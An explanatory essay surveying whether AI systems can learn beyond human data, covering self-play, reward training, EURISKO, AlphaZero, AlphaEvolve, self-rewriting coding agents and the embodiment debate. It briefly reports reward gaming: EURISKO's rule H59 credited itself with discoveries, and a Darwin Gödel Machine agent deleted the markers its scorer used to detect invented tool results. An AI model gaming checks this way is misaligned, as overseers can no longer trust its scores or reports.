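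On AppWorld, a model with 30 billion parameters completed 25 per cent of the test tasks before training and 60 per cent after self-play. Training on tasks written by people instead gave 63 per cent. Self-play followed by human-written tasks gave 69 per cent, which suggests that the two methods teach partly different things. The gap between self-play and human-written tasks was wider on household tasks, where smaller models reached 85 per cent with self-play and 96 per cent with human-written tasks. All these models had learned from human text before the experiment began.

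*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) went further and started from random numbers. One network, the generator, writes programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and a second network, the learner, tries to predict the bytes they output. The generator gets a higher reward when learning from a program's output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Rewarding unpredictable output would have encouraged the generator to produce random noise.

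By round 512, the generator had written programs that output the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers would have expected random programs to take more than 53,000 rounds to produce it. The learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and music, although it had trained on none of them. It could work out how to reverse a string from examples in its input. Presumably it had learned patterns, such as repetition and nesting, that occur in many kinds of data.

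This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that running code can teach a network something general without any human text. But the result is small, because the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and training on artificial grammars designed by people worked better for predicting text and code. The researchers also used some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They distinguish patterns that many sources of data share from facts about one particular world, which they accept a system can learn only through contact with that world. For example, a network could not learn that Paris is in France from running programs alone.

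### Does reward training add abilities?

Systems such as Absolute Zero improve a model that has already been trained on a vast amount of human text. A sceptic can say that the rewards only bring out abilities the model already had. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing models before and after reward training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both versions many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is:

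1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly fail the first time. Over 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 92 per cent. If reward training then raises the chance per attempt to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem sometimes before that training.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. The models trained with rewards did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. The coding results are especially useful because a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The original models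 could also solve nearly every problem the trained ones could. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

Later studies support part of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate test, though, much longer training raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent even when the scoring ignored formatting mistakes. *Select and Improve* (2026) compared models that had learned to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. During reward training, models that had learned only one direction improved only on problems suited to that direction, while those that had learned both improved on every kind of problem, apparently because they had more strategies to choose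 from.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why rewards often fail to extend a model's reach. A common method of training compares each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts, even though these are the problems it most needs to learn.

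Cai and colleagues got past this by giving each model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability before each of three rounds of reward training. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Part of the new ability came from those solutions, so the result is only limited evidence that models can learn from feedback alone.

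Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found stronger evidence that rewards can teach a model something new. They trained a small model from scratch on puzzles with known rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, one rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". Applying them one at a time takes "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They then rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter in a limited amount of text. The model began to take shortcuts it had never seen in training, such as going from "bae" to "a" in a single step, and to reuse them in other puzzles.

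At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the model could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that shortcuts appeared much more readily when the model's earlier training included several simplifying steps in a row than when it included a similar number scattered about.

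The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logical formulas. The model learned some shortcuts that the training problems required. It also learned one they didn't require, which was that "X, or exactly one of Y and Y" simplifies to X, because two identical statements are either both true or both false. It used this shortcut correctly in seven of nine test problems.

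The puzzles were hard because the long solution didn't fit in the space allowed. With more room, the original model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The training may have taught it to combine steps rather than to reach answers it could not have reached otherwise. But people also learn this way. A student who knows the rules of algebra still has to discover which series of steps are worth treating as one, and knowing each rule is not the same as already knowing the method.

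Yue and colleagues' results show that much of the benefit of reward training in 2025 came from making good answers more likely. The results don't show that all reward training works this way, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce something different. They also acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, so whether a model had an ability before training depends on how many attempts one counts.

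Their finding also doesn't show that the solutions came from people, because a model's 256 attempts can include solutions that weren't in its training text. If the original model solves a new problem once in 64 tries, it may have combined things it learned from many sources. Reward training makes the model produce that combination more reliably, and the verifier can confirm without human help that it works.

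### Experience and imitation

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, argued in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from experience. According to *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), they wrote that AI was fast running out of new things to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. A system that imitates people needs another source to learn what people don't already know. Silver and Sutton proposed that systems act in an environment over long periods and learn from the consequences, with rewards based on what an action did rather than on a person's judgement beforehand of whether it looked like a good idea.

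NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton showed an audience a video of a baby crawling about and examining toys, and said that language models lack the baby's ability to generate new knowledge through experience. That is a fair description of a model that only predicts human text. It fits Absolute Zero less well, because that system tries things and changes in response to results that nobody supplied in advance. Unlike the baby, though, it does this only during training and only with programs.

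The experiments so far give more support to adding experience to human data than to replacing human data with experience. In Explorer-Zero, models trained on their own tasks and then on human ones did better than models trained only on human tasks. Absolute Zero worked best when the starting model had already learned a lot about code. Nearly all the systems that learn from running programs still get their language, and most of their knowledge, from human data.

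The feedback itself doesn't come from people, however, which matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. A weakness of that argument was that human judges reward what they believe, which may be false. When Python checks an answer, the result doesn't depend on a judge's beliefs. If training strengthens a state because it helps the model predict a program's output, there is a good case that the state is about the program. On that account, at least some of a coding model's states could refer to things without a human reader to interpret them.

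A model that learns by running code has real contact with programs, files and numbers, and the results can prove it wrong. But it has no such contact with most of what its words describe. In Liu and colleagues' simulated household, an apple can go in the fridge because programmers wrote a rule allowing it. If they had left out the fact that apples rot, a model could not have learned it by practicing there.

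A program can take in information about the physical world, for example by reading a clock or a thermometer. Absolute Zero filters out much of this information because it rejects any program that gives different outputs on two runs. A program that printed the temperature of the room would fail if the room warmed up between runs.

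## Can a program go beyond what its human makers knew?

A model that learns by running code gets results that nobody wrote down for it. The origin claim, that everything such a program seems to know came from people, could still be true if those results only repeated what people had already worked out. Ada Lovelace made a version of this claim in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

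In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered the suggestion that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer who tells a computer to find the millionth prime knows what she has ordered it to do, but she still has to run the program to learn that the answer is 15,485,863.

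Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since bugs are surprising too. Turing's better reply was that a machine could learn. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes his "child machine", which a teacher would shape through training and feedback such as reward and punishment. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine, so the machine would no longer be doing only what someone knew how to order it to do. He also doubted that people are more original, since a person's original work may have grown out of what a teacher taught them.

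People cause everything a program does, in the sense that they built the computer and started the process, but that doesn't mean the program is limited to what they know. A chess coach is partly responsible for a pupil's skill, yet the pupil may learn to beat the coach. Refuting the claim that a program can't go beyond its makers' knowledge would require a correct result that nobody already had, and a record of how much people helped while the program was finding it.

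### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. AM arrived at numbers, addition, multiplication and the primes, all of which mathematicians already knew. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good began to fall, from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

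In *EURISKO*, Lenat later explained AM's early success in a way that favours the origin claim. AM made small changes to code written in Lisp, a programming language so closely related to mathematics that the altered code often expressed a sensible mathematical idea. Some of the knowledge was therefore in the language, which people had designed. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM did not fulfil its promise, and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

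Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so that heuristics could change other heuristics. In one case it revised a rule called H12.

1. H12 had often been successful, so another rule proposed making it more general.
2. EURISKO replaced "and" with "or" in the conditions that said when H12 might be relevant.
3. The new version claimed to be relevant more often, but it was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it.
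4. EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It tried them out, and permanently kept one that said never to replace "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game and a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. It simulated about 10,000 battles, and after each one it looked for rules that explained why the winning design had won. In the 1981 national tournament, most entrants brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships but destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. EURISKO won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

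Lenat had never played Traveller before the tournament, so he couldn't have supplied the strategy. It didn't come from the game's designers either, since their own computer analysis had recommended about 20 very large ships. But many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. When a ship took a hit to its crew, the rules cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100 and did no harm.

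Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. Nobody else could easily check this, because he kept the source code private, and it appeared in public archives only in 2023. Ren and colleagues report that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber objected in 1987 that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to judge its output and prune bad rules.

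EURISKO had trouble judging its own work. One rule it wrote, H59, soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it. EURISKO's attempts to rewrite the code that controlled its overall behaviour always caused bugs. It had found a design that its maker, the other players and the game's designers had all missed, but it needed a person to correct it.

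### AlphaZero

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. People gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games or advice on strategy. It started with a neural network with random parameters and trained by playing against itself.

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore what might happen next, and usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
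3. AlphaZero plays the game to the end, and the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time, which people had refined for years. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It can't have learned this skill from human players, because its training included no human games.

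People did supply the rules, the network's design and the training method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that people design the learning algorithm in self-play systems like this, and that it stays fixed. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, since a computer can play chess exactly, and it played 44 million games of chess in training. It performed poorly by Chollet's standard, which counts how much experience a learner needs. But the origin claim concerns where knowledge comes from, and AlphaZero refutes it for board games.

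### AlphaEvolve

Unlike AlphaZero, which produced players, AlphaEvolve produces programs. Google DeepMind announced this coding agent in 2025, and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A user provides a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop.

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
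2. A language model proposes a change to one of them, in the form of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
3. A computer runs the new program and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve adds promising programs to the database for later rounds.

This resembles genetic programming, except that the changes come from a language model instead of being random. They draw on what people have written, but the scores come from running the code, so a bad change scores poorly even if it looks convincing.

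AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve started from a standard search program and wrote a better one, which found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

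Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen's method "in this setting" for 56 years. The qualification matters, because Shmuel Winograd had published another method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications. It relies on this identity:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right-hand side has more multiplications, but x₁x₂ depends only on the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on the second, so a computer can work them out once and reuse them. For two 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications for the main products and 16 for the reusable ones. But the identity assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Winograd's method therefore can't multiply large matrices by treating them as grids of smaller ones, as Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods can. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, AlphaEvolve's method takes about 10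 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. In 2022, an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, found a method that takes 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

The result was therefore new, but narrower than "the first method with 48 multiplications" suggests. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. One problem is to find how many spheres can touch another sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, and AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 to 593. Mathematicians suggested most of the problems and helped put them in a form that a computer could score.

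AlphaEvolve also sped up code used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. This is a small case of a program improving the process that makes its successor. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that over the following year the program proposed a circuit that the company considered counterintuitive but built into its next AI chips. It also found better bounds for Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before some pattern has to appear.

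The same report says that AlphaEvolve helped mathematicians, including Terence Tao, solve problems posed by Paul Erdős. Tao describes using it to look for counterexamples quickly, which makes it easier for people to find proofs. Claims about Erdős problems need checking because a problem can stay listed as open after somebody has solved it. In October 2025, staff at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

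### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve changes whatever program the user gives it, but some coding agents change their own code. In 2003, Schmidhuber described a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with testing.

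The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a harness that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads the record of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its harness. The system then tests the new agent. If the agent can still edit code, it joins an archive, and any agent in the archive may become the parent of another. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen.

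Over 80 rounds, the agents went from solving 20 per cent to 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They had learned to view and edit part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search hadn't used. With that model, the original harness solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

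People had written the step that turned test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents couldn't alter it. *Hyperagents* makes that step part of the code the agent can rewrite. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence. An agent can compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's, instead of studying one failure at a time. All three teams used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

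| System | What it can rewrite | What people fixed | Polyglot score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and working methods | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and how test results become instructions | 14.2% to 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Its tools, its working methods and its procedure for improving itself | The model, the tests and the choice of parents | 8.4% to 26.7% |
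| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its tools and working methods | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the kinds of comparison | 50.8% to 93.3% |

Hyperagents ran with the same model settings as the Darwin Gödel Machine and gained about as much, although nobody had designed it specifically for coding. The Mendel Gödel Machine used a different language model, so its higher scores don't by themselves show that its method is better. Zhang and colleagues also tried Hyperagents on tasks other than coding, including writing the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents evolved on rewards for walking forward, then had to write one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. They nearly always wrote rewards that made it jump. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task often wrote rewards that only made the robot stand tall, though the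 difference in average scores was too small to be conclusive.

In all three systems the language model stayed the same. The gains came from organising its work better, and experienced programmers already knew that it helps to make several attempts and choose the best. These experiments show that a program can improve itself without a person writing the changes, but they are weaker evidence than AlphaEvolve that a program can find something people didn't know. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It describes an agent that rewrites itself and the instructions for a second agent, which designs algorithms for optimisation problems. Starting from a simple template, the agents produced algorithms that beat recent human-designed ones on three kinds of problem.

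### Telling improvements from bugs

Human programmers can't tell just by thinking whether a change to a large program will help, so they run it and see. The Darwin Gödel Machine does the same. This is one reply to the objection that self-improving programs can't tell an improvement from a bug because the difference depends on the world as well as the code. The machine's archive also gives it some protection against being misled by a single test. Twice during its run on SWE-bench, a change lowered an agent's score but later led to agents better than any before them.

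A subtler version of the objection rests on a regress. The most important thing about a new version is how well it can make the next version, which depends on how well that one can make the version after it, and so on. Zhang and colleagues measured this ability for one step. They kept the part of an agent that does the rewriting unchanged, let it produce up to 50 new agents for grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and recorded how much better the best one was than the starting agent. The original rewriter typically produced no improvement. Rewriters that had evolved on other tasks, reviewing papers and training robots, produced a large improvement. The measurement stops after one step, but people also judge teachers by their pupils without waiting to see how well the pupils teach.

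The objection holds when the score leaves out something people care about. EURISKO's H59 raised its own score without finding anything. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for not inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results. AlphaEvolve does not handle tasks that need experiments by hand, because it can't score them automatically. A program can recognise an improvement when it has a reliable test, but for most of these systems people have to provide the test.

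### Does computability theory rule it out?

In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy* (BLOG@CACM), AI researcher Walid Saba argues that computers can never automate programming. Suppose an AI writes a program, A, and checks it with a test program, T1. If T1 never finishes, the AI can't determine whether A or T1 is at fault. It could write T2 to test T1, but T2 might not finish either. Saba concludes that automatic programming leads to the halting problem, which no program can solve.

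The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing's work of 1936 led to the proof that no program can always do this. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

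This shows that no method works for every program, but a method could still work for the programs people want. A tester can reject any program that hasn't finished within a minute. This sometimes rejects a correct but slow program, but the test always ends. A programmer, human or machine, can also choose to write programs that are easy to check, such as a loop that counts down from ten. The verifier in Wilf and colleagues' experiments accepted only programs that it could prove correct, and the model still learned to write more programs that passed.

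If the argument worked, it would also rule out human programmers. For example, one simple program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one, repeating this until it reaches 1. Mathematicians studied this procedure for decades without determining whether it stops for every starting number. Saba compares human intuition to Turing's oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. But there is no evidence that people have such a device, and they write useful software without one. Carlini's agents also wrote a working compiler, though Saba might answer that compilers aren't a novel problem.

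### The discoveries of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been unsolved since 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text, because no proof existed when it was trained.

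People still contributed a great deal. Mathematicians had studied the problem for more than a century and a half, and others had built Lean and its library of checked mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This resembles Lenat's account of winning with EURISKO, except that here the person fell behind.

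A result from December 2026 appears to have needed less guidance. The invariant subspace problem is about operators, which are rules for transforming a space. If you rotate ordinary space around an axis, for example, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace apart from the trivial ones. By the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without one on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but the question for Hilbert spaces remained open.

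According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, by the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found an operator on a Hilbert space with no nontrivial invariant subspace. The five-page paper presenting the result lists Claude as its author. People had posed the problem and solved related ones. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, which also passed computer proof checkers. If this account is complete, the central idea came from the model.

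People disagree about who had the central idea behind OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The computer-checked proof, published in September 2026, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model.

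A proof checker can't settle where the idea came from, because it only checks whether the proof is correct. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the method and the agents did the long work of turning it into a proof. That would still be more than copying, since nobody had published a complete proof, but it would be much weaker evidence of originality. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force. They had heavy help from AI.

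In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, from CNN, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them.

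The Copenhagen team had apparently found the system already, so even if the agents found it independently, the case is poor evidence that a program went beyond what people knew. It may still show that a program can reach the same result by itself. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, and finding out takes laboratory work as well as searching databases. The two mathematical results from Anthropic are much better evidence against the origin claim, because many experts had tried and failed to solve those famous problems.

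### Choosing what to try

People chose the problem in most of these cases, and in several they also steered the search. Lenat's main contribution to EURISKO was judging which of its ideas deserved more time. Researchers sometimes call such judgement taste, and a sceptic could argue that programs only carry out searches that human taste directs.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same separate coding agent always ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

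The model presumably learned much of its taste from papers that people wrote, as young researchers do. But it couldn't have matched the best experts, let alone beaten them, just by averaging what people usually try. AI research suits this kind of test because a computer can run the experiments and get results quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks themselves, and a model could be very good at planning experiments on a given question without being able to tell which questions are worth asking.

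## Does general intelligence need a body?

The programs that proved theorems and planned experiments in 2026 had no bodies apart from the computers they ran on, but every creature that people agree is generally intelligent has one. It is hard to tell whether general intelligence requires a body because, as Bakshi points out in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), human intelligence is the only example available to study. A body might be essential, or it might be incidental, like having ten fingers.

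Arguments on this subject often run together four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Human minds depend on bodies | Experiments on people |
| A body is the easiest route to machine intelligence | The cost and results of building robots, compared with software |
| Some interaction is necessary | Comparisons of systems that act with systems that only observe |
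| A physical body is necessary | One generally intelligent system without a body would refute it |

Müller (2013), in *20 years after the embodied mind*, similarly separates claims about people, engineering and necessity, and stresses that they are logically independent. He accepts that human thinking is closely tied to the body and that giving a system a body often helps engineers. But he thinks a body is probably not necessary for cognition, unless symbols turn out to need grounding. The claim about interaction is also separate, since a program can act on files and databases without moving anything.

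### How bodies shape human thought

Müller describes several experiments in which the body affects thinking. In one, people who saw a picture of a coffee cup with its handle on the right pressed a button faster with the right hand than with the left. In another, people made to nod were more likely to agree with a statement. Not all such findings are reliable. Müller also mentions a study in which people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but a team that repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing found the effect only when the experimenters expected it.

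According to Bakshi's summary, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the broader claim in 1999 that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience through systematic metaphors. For example, people say that prices rise, perhaps because they have all seen the water level rise as they fill a glass.

That may explain where the concept came from, but someone can use a concept without repeating its history. The phrase "prices rise" is already in the text a model is trained on, along with what economists have written about prices. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes the weak view that some human concepts have a sensory basis from the strong view that all of them do, and reports that the evidence favours the weak view, especially for mathematics. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who holds the strong view about people,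 accepts that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

### Dreyfus on skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most programs applied rules to facts that programmers had written down. He observed that a learner driver follows rules, slowly and badly, while an experienced driver doesn't seem to follow any. The experienced driver has a bodily skill that carries over to new roads. Dreyfus thought perception was a skill too. To feel that a cloth is silk, you have to move your hand over it in the right way and know roughly what to expect.

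He also thought that people notice what is relevant because they are already involved in a situation. When you bet on a horse race, the jockey's record matters, but so might his mother's death the day before. Nobody could list in advance every fact that might affect a race, and a program that checked each fact it knew would never finish.

In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) explain that Dreyfus said a computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, including chess. They correct the popular story that he said computers would never play good chess. He did doubt that this approach to chess would work in practice, because checking every possible game would take far too long and he thought nobody could turn an expert's sense of which moves deserve attention into rules.

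Martin and Williams argue that he missed another possibility, that a computer could exploit people's skill without anyone having to put that skill into words. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it had 700,000 grandmaster games in memory. It could look up a position and favour moves that strong players had often chosen and that had led to wins. Language models do something similar with a much larger record of what people have done.

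A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the recorded skill still came from people with bodies. AlphaZero is a better counterexample, because it learned chess without any human games. It followed exact rules for arithmetic, but none of those rules specified which moves are good. Dreyfus also argued that recognizing speech needs a bodily grasp of the whole situation, but computers now transcribe the speech of people they have never encountered. His arguments are strong against attempts to write intelligence out as rules, but much weaker against machines that learn it.

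He didn't think that only living things could be intelligent, either. He saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its parts were enough like ours.

### Robots or software?

Brooks (1991) made the engineering case for bodies in *Intelligence Without Representation*. Robot builders usually had one part of the program model the world, another plan and a third carry out the plan. Brooks instead built robots in layers, each connecting sensing directly to movement. In one robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. No part of the robot needed a complete model of the room, because its sensors could check the room itself. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

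Critics thought Brooks rejected every kind of internal representation. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his reply that his robots could have "partial models of the world".

Animals give some support to this approach, because a good body can greatly reduce the computing an animal needs to do. According to Müller, a cockroach has about a million neurons, but only 200 run from its brain to its body, so its legs must largely control themselves. Even a dead trout can hold its position in a stream for a while, because its body uses the swirling water.

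But a trout's shape doesn't help it plan. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agrees with Brooks that creatures can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but argues that there is a limit to what they can do without concepts.

Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, objected that software agents also work in real environments, such as operating systems and databases. Experiments there are cheaper and avoid many problems of vision and movement that he considered peripheral. He proposed "softbots", or software robots. The Internet Softbot, which Etzioni and Weld (1994) describe in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, used file and mail commands to act on its environment and search services to perceive it.

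Today's coding agents work in much the same way, and the strongest general systems of 2026 were developed using text, code and software environments rather than mobile robots. Etzioni's approach has been the easier one so far, but partly because people with bodies had already written down so much. Nobody knows how well it would have worked without that text.

### Is watching enough?

A softbot acts, while a model in the first stage of training only predicts a record of what others did. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an agent has to interact with something to understand causes. For instance, someone who only watches a barometer will see the needle fall before storms, but may not know whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm until they try it.

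Their further claim that a program without interaction couldn't generalise beyond its training is too strong. A person can read that somebody pushed the needle and nothing happened, and text is full of such reports. Li and colleagues trained their Othello model only on predicting moves in recorded games, but it could still find the legal moves on boards that no real game could produce.

A passive learner can therefore learn from the results of other people's experiments. To learn the result of an experiment nobody has tried, it has to interact with things itself, unless it can work out the answer by reasoning, as in mathematics. It doesn't need arms or legs to learn from other people's results or from its own interactions.

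### The enactive argument

Enactive theories hold that a mind arises from a living thing's activity in its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), arguing that perception and action are inseparable in lived cognition. Thompson later tied meaning to life itself. *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* (Ishita, 2026) illustrates his view with a bacterium that detects sugar. The sugar is food to the bacterium because the bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and it may die if it mistakes poison for food.

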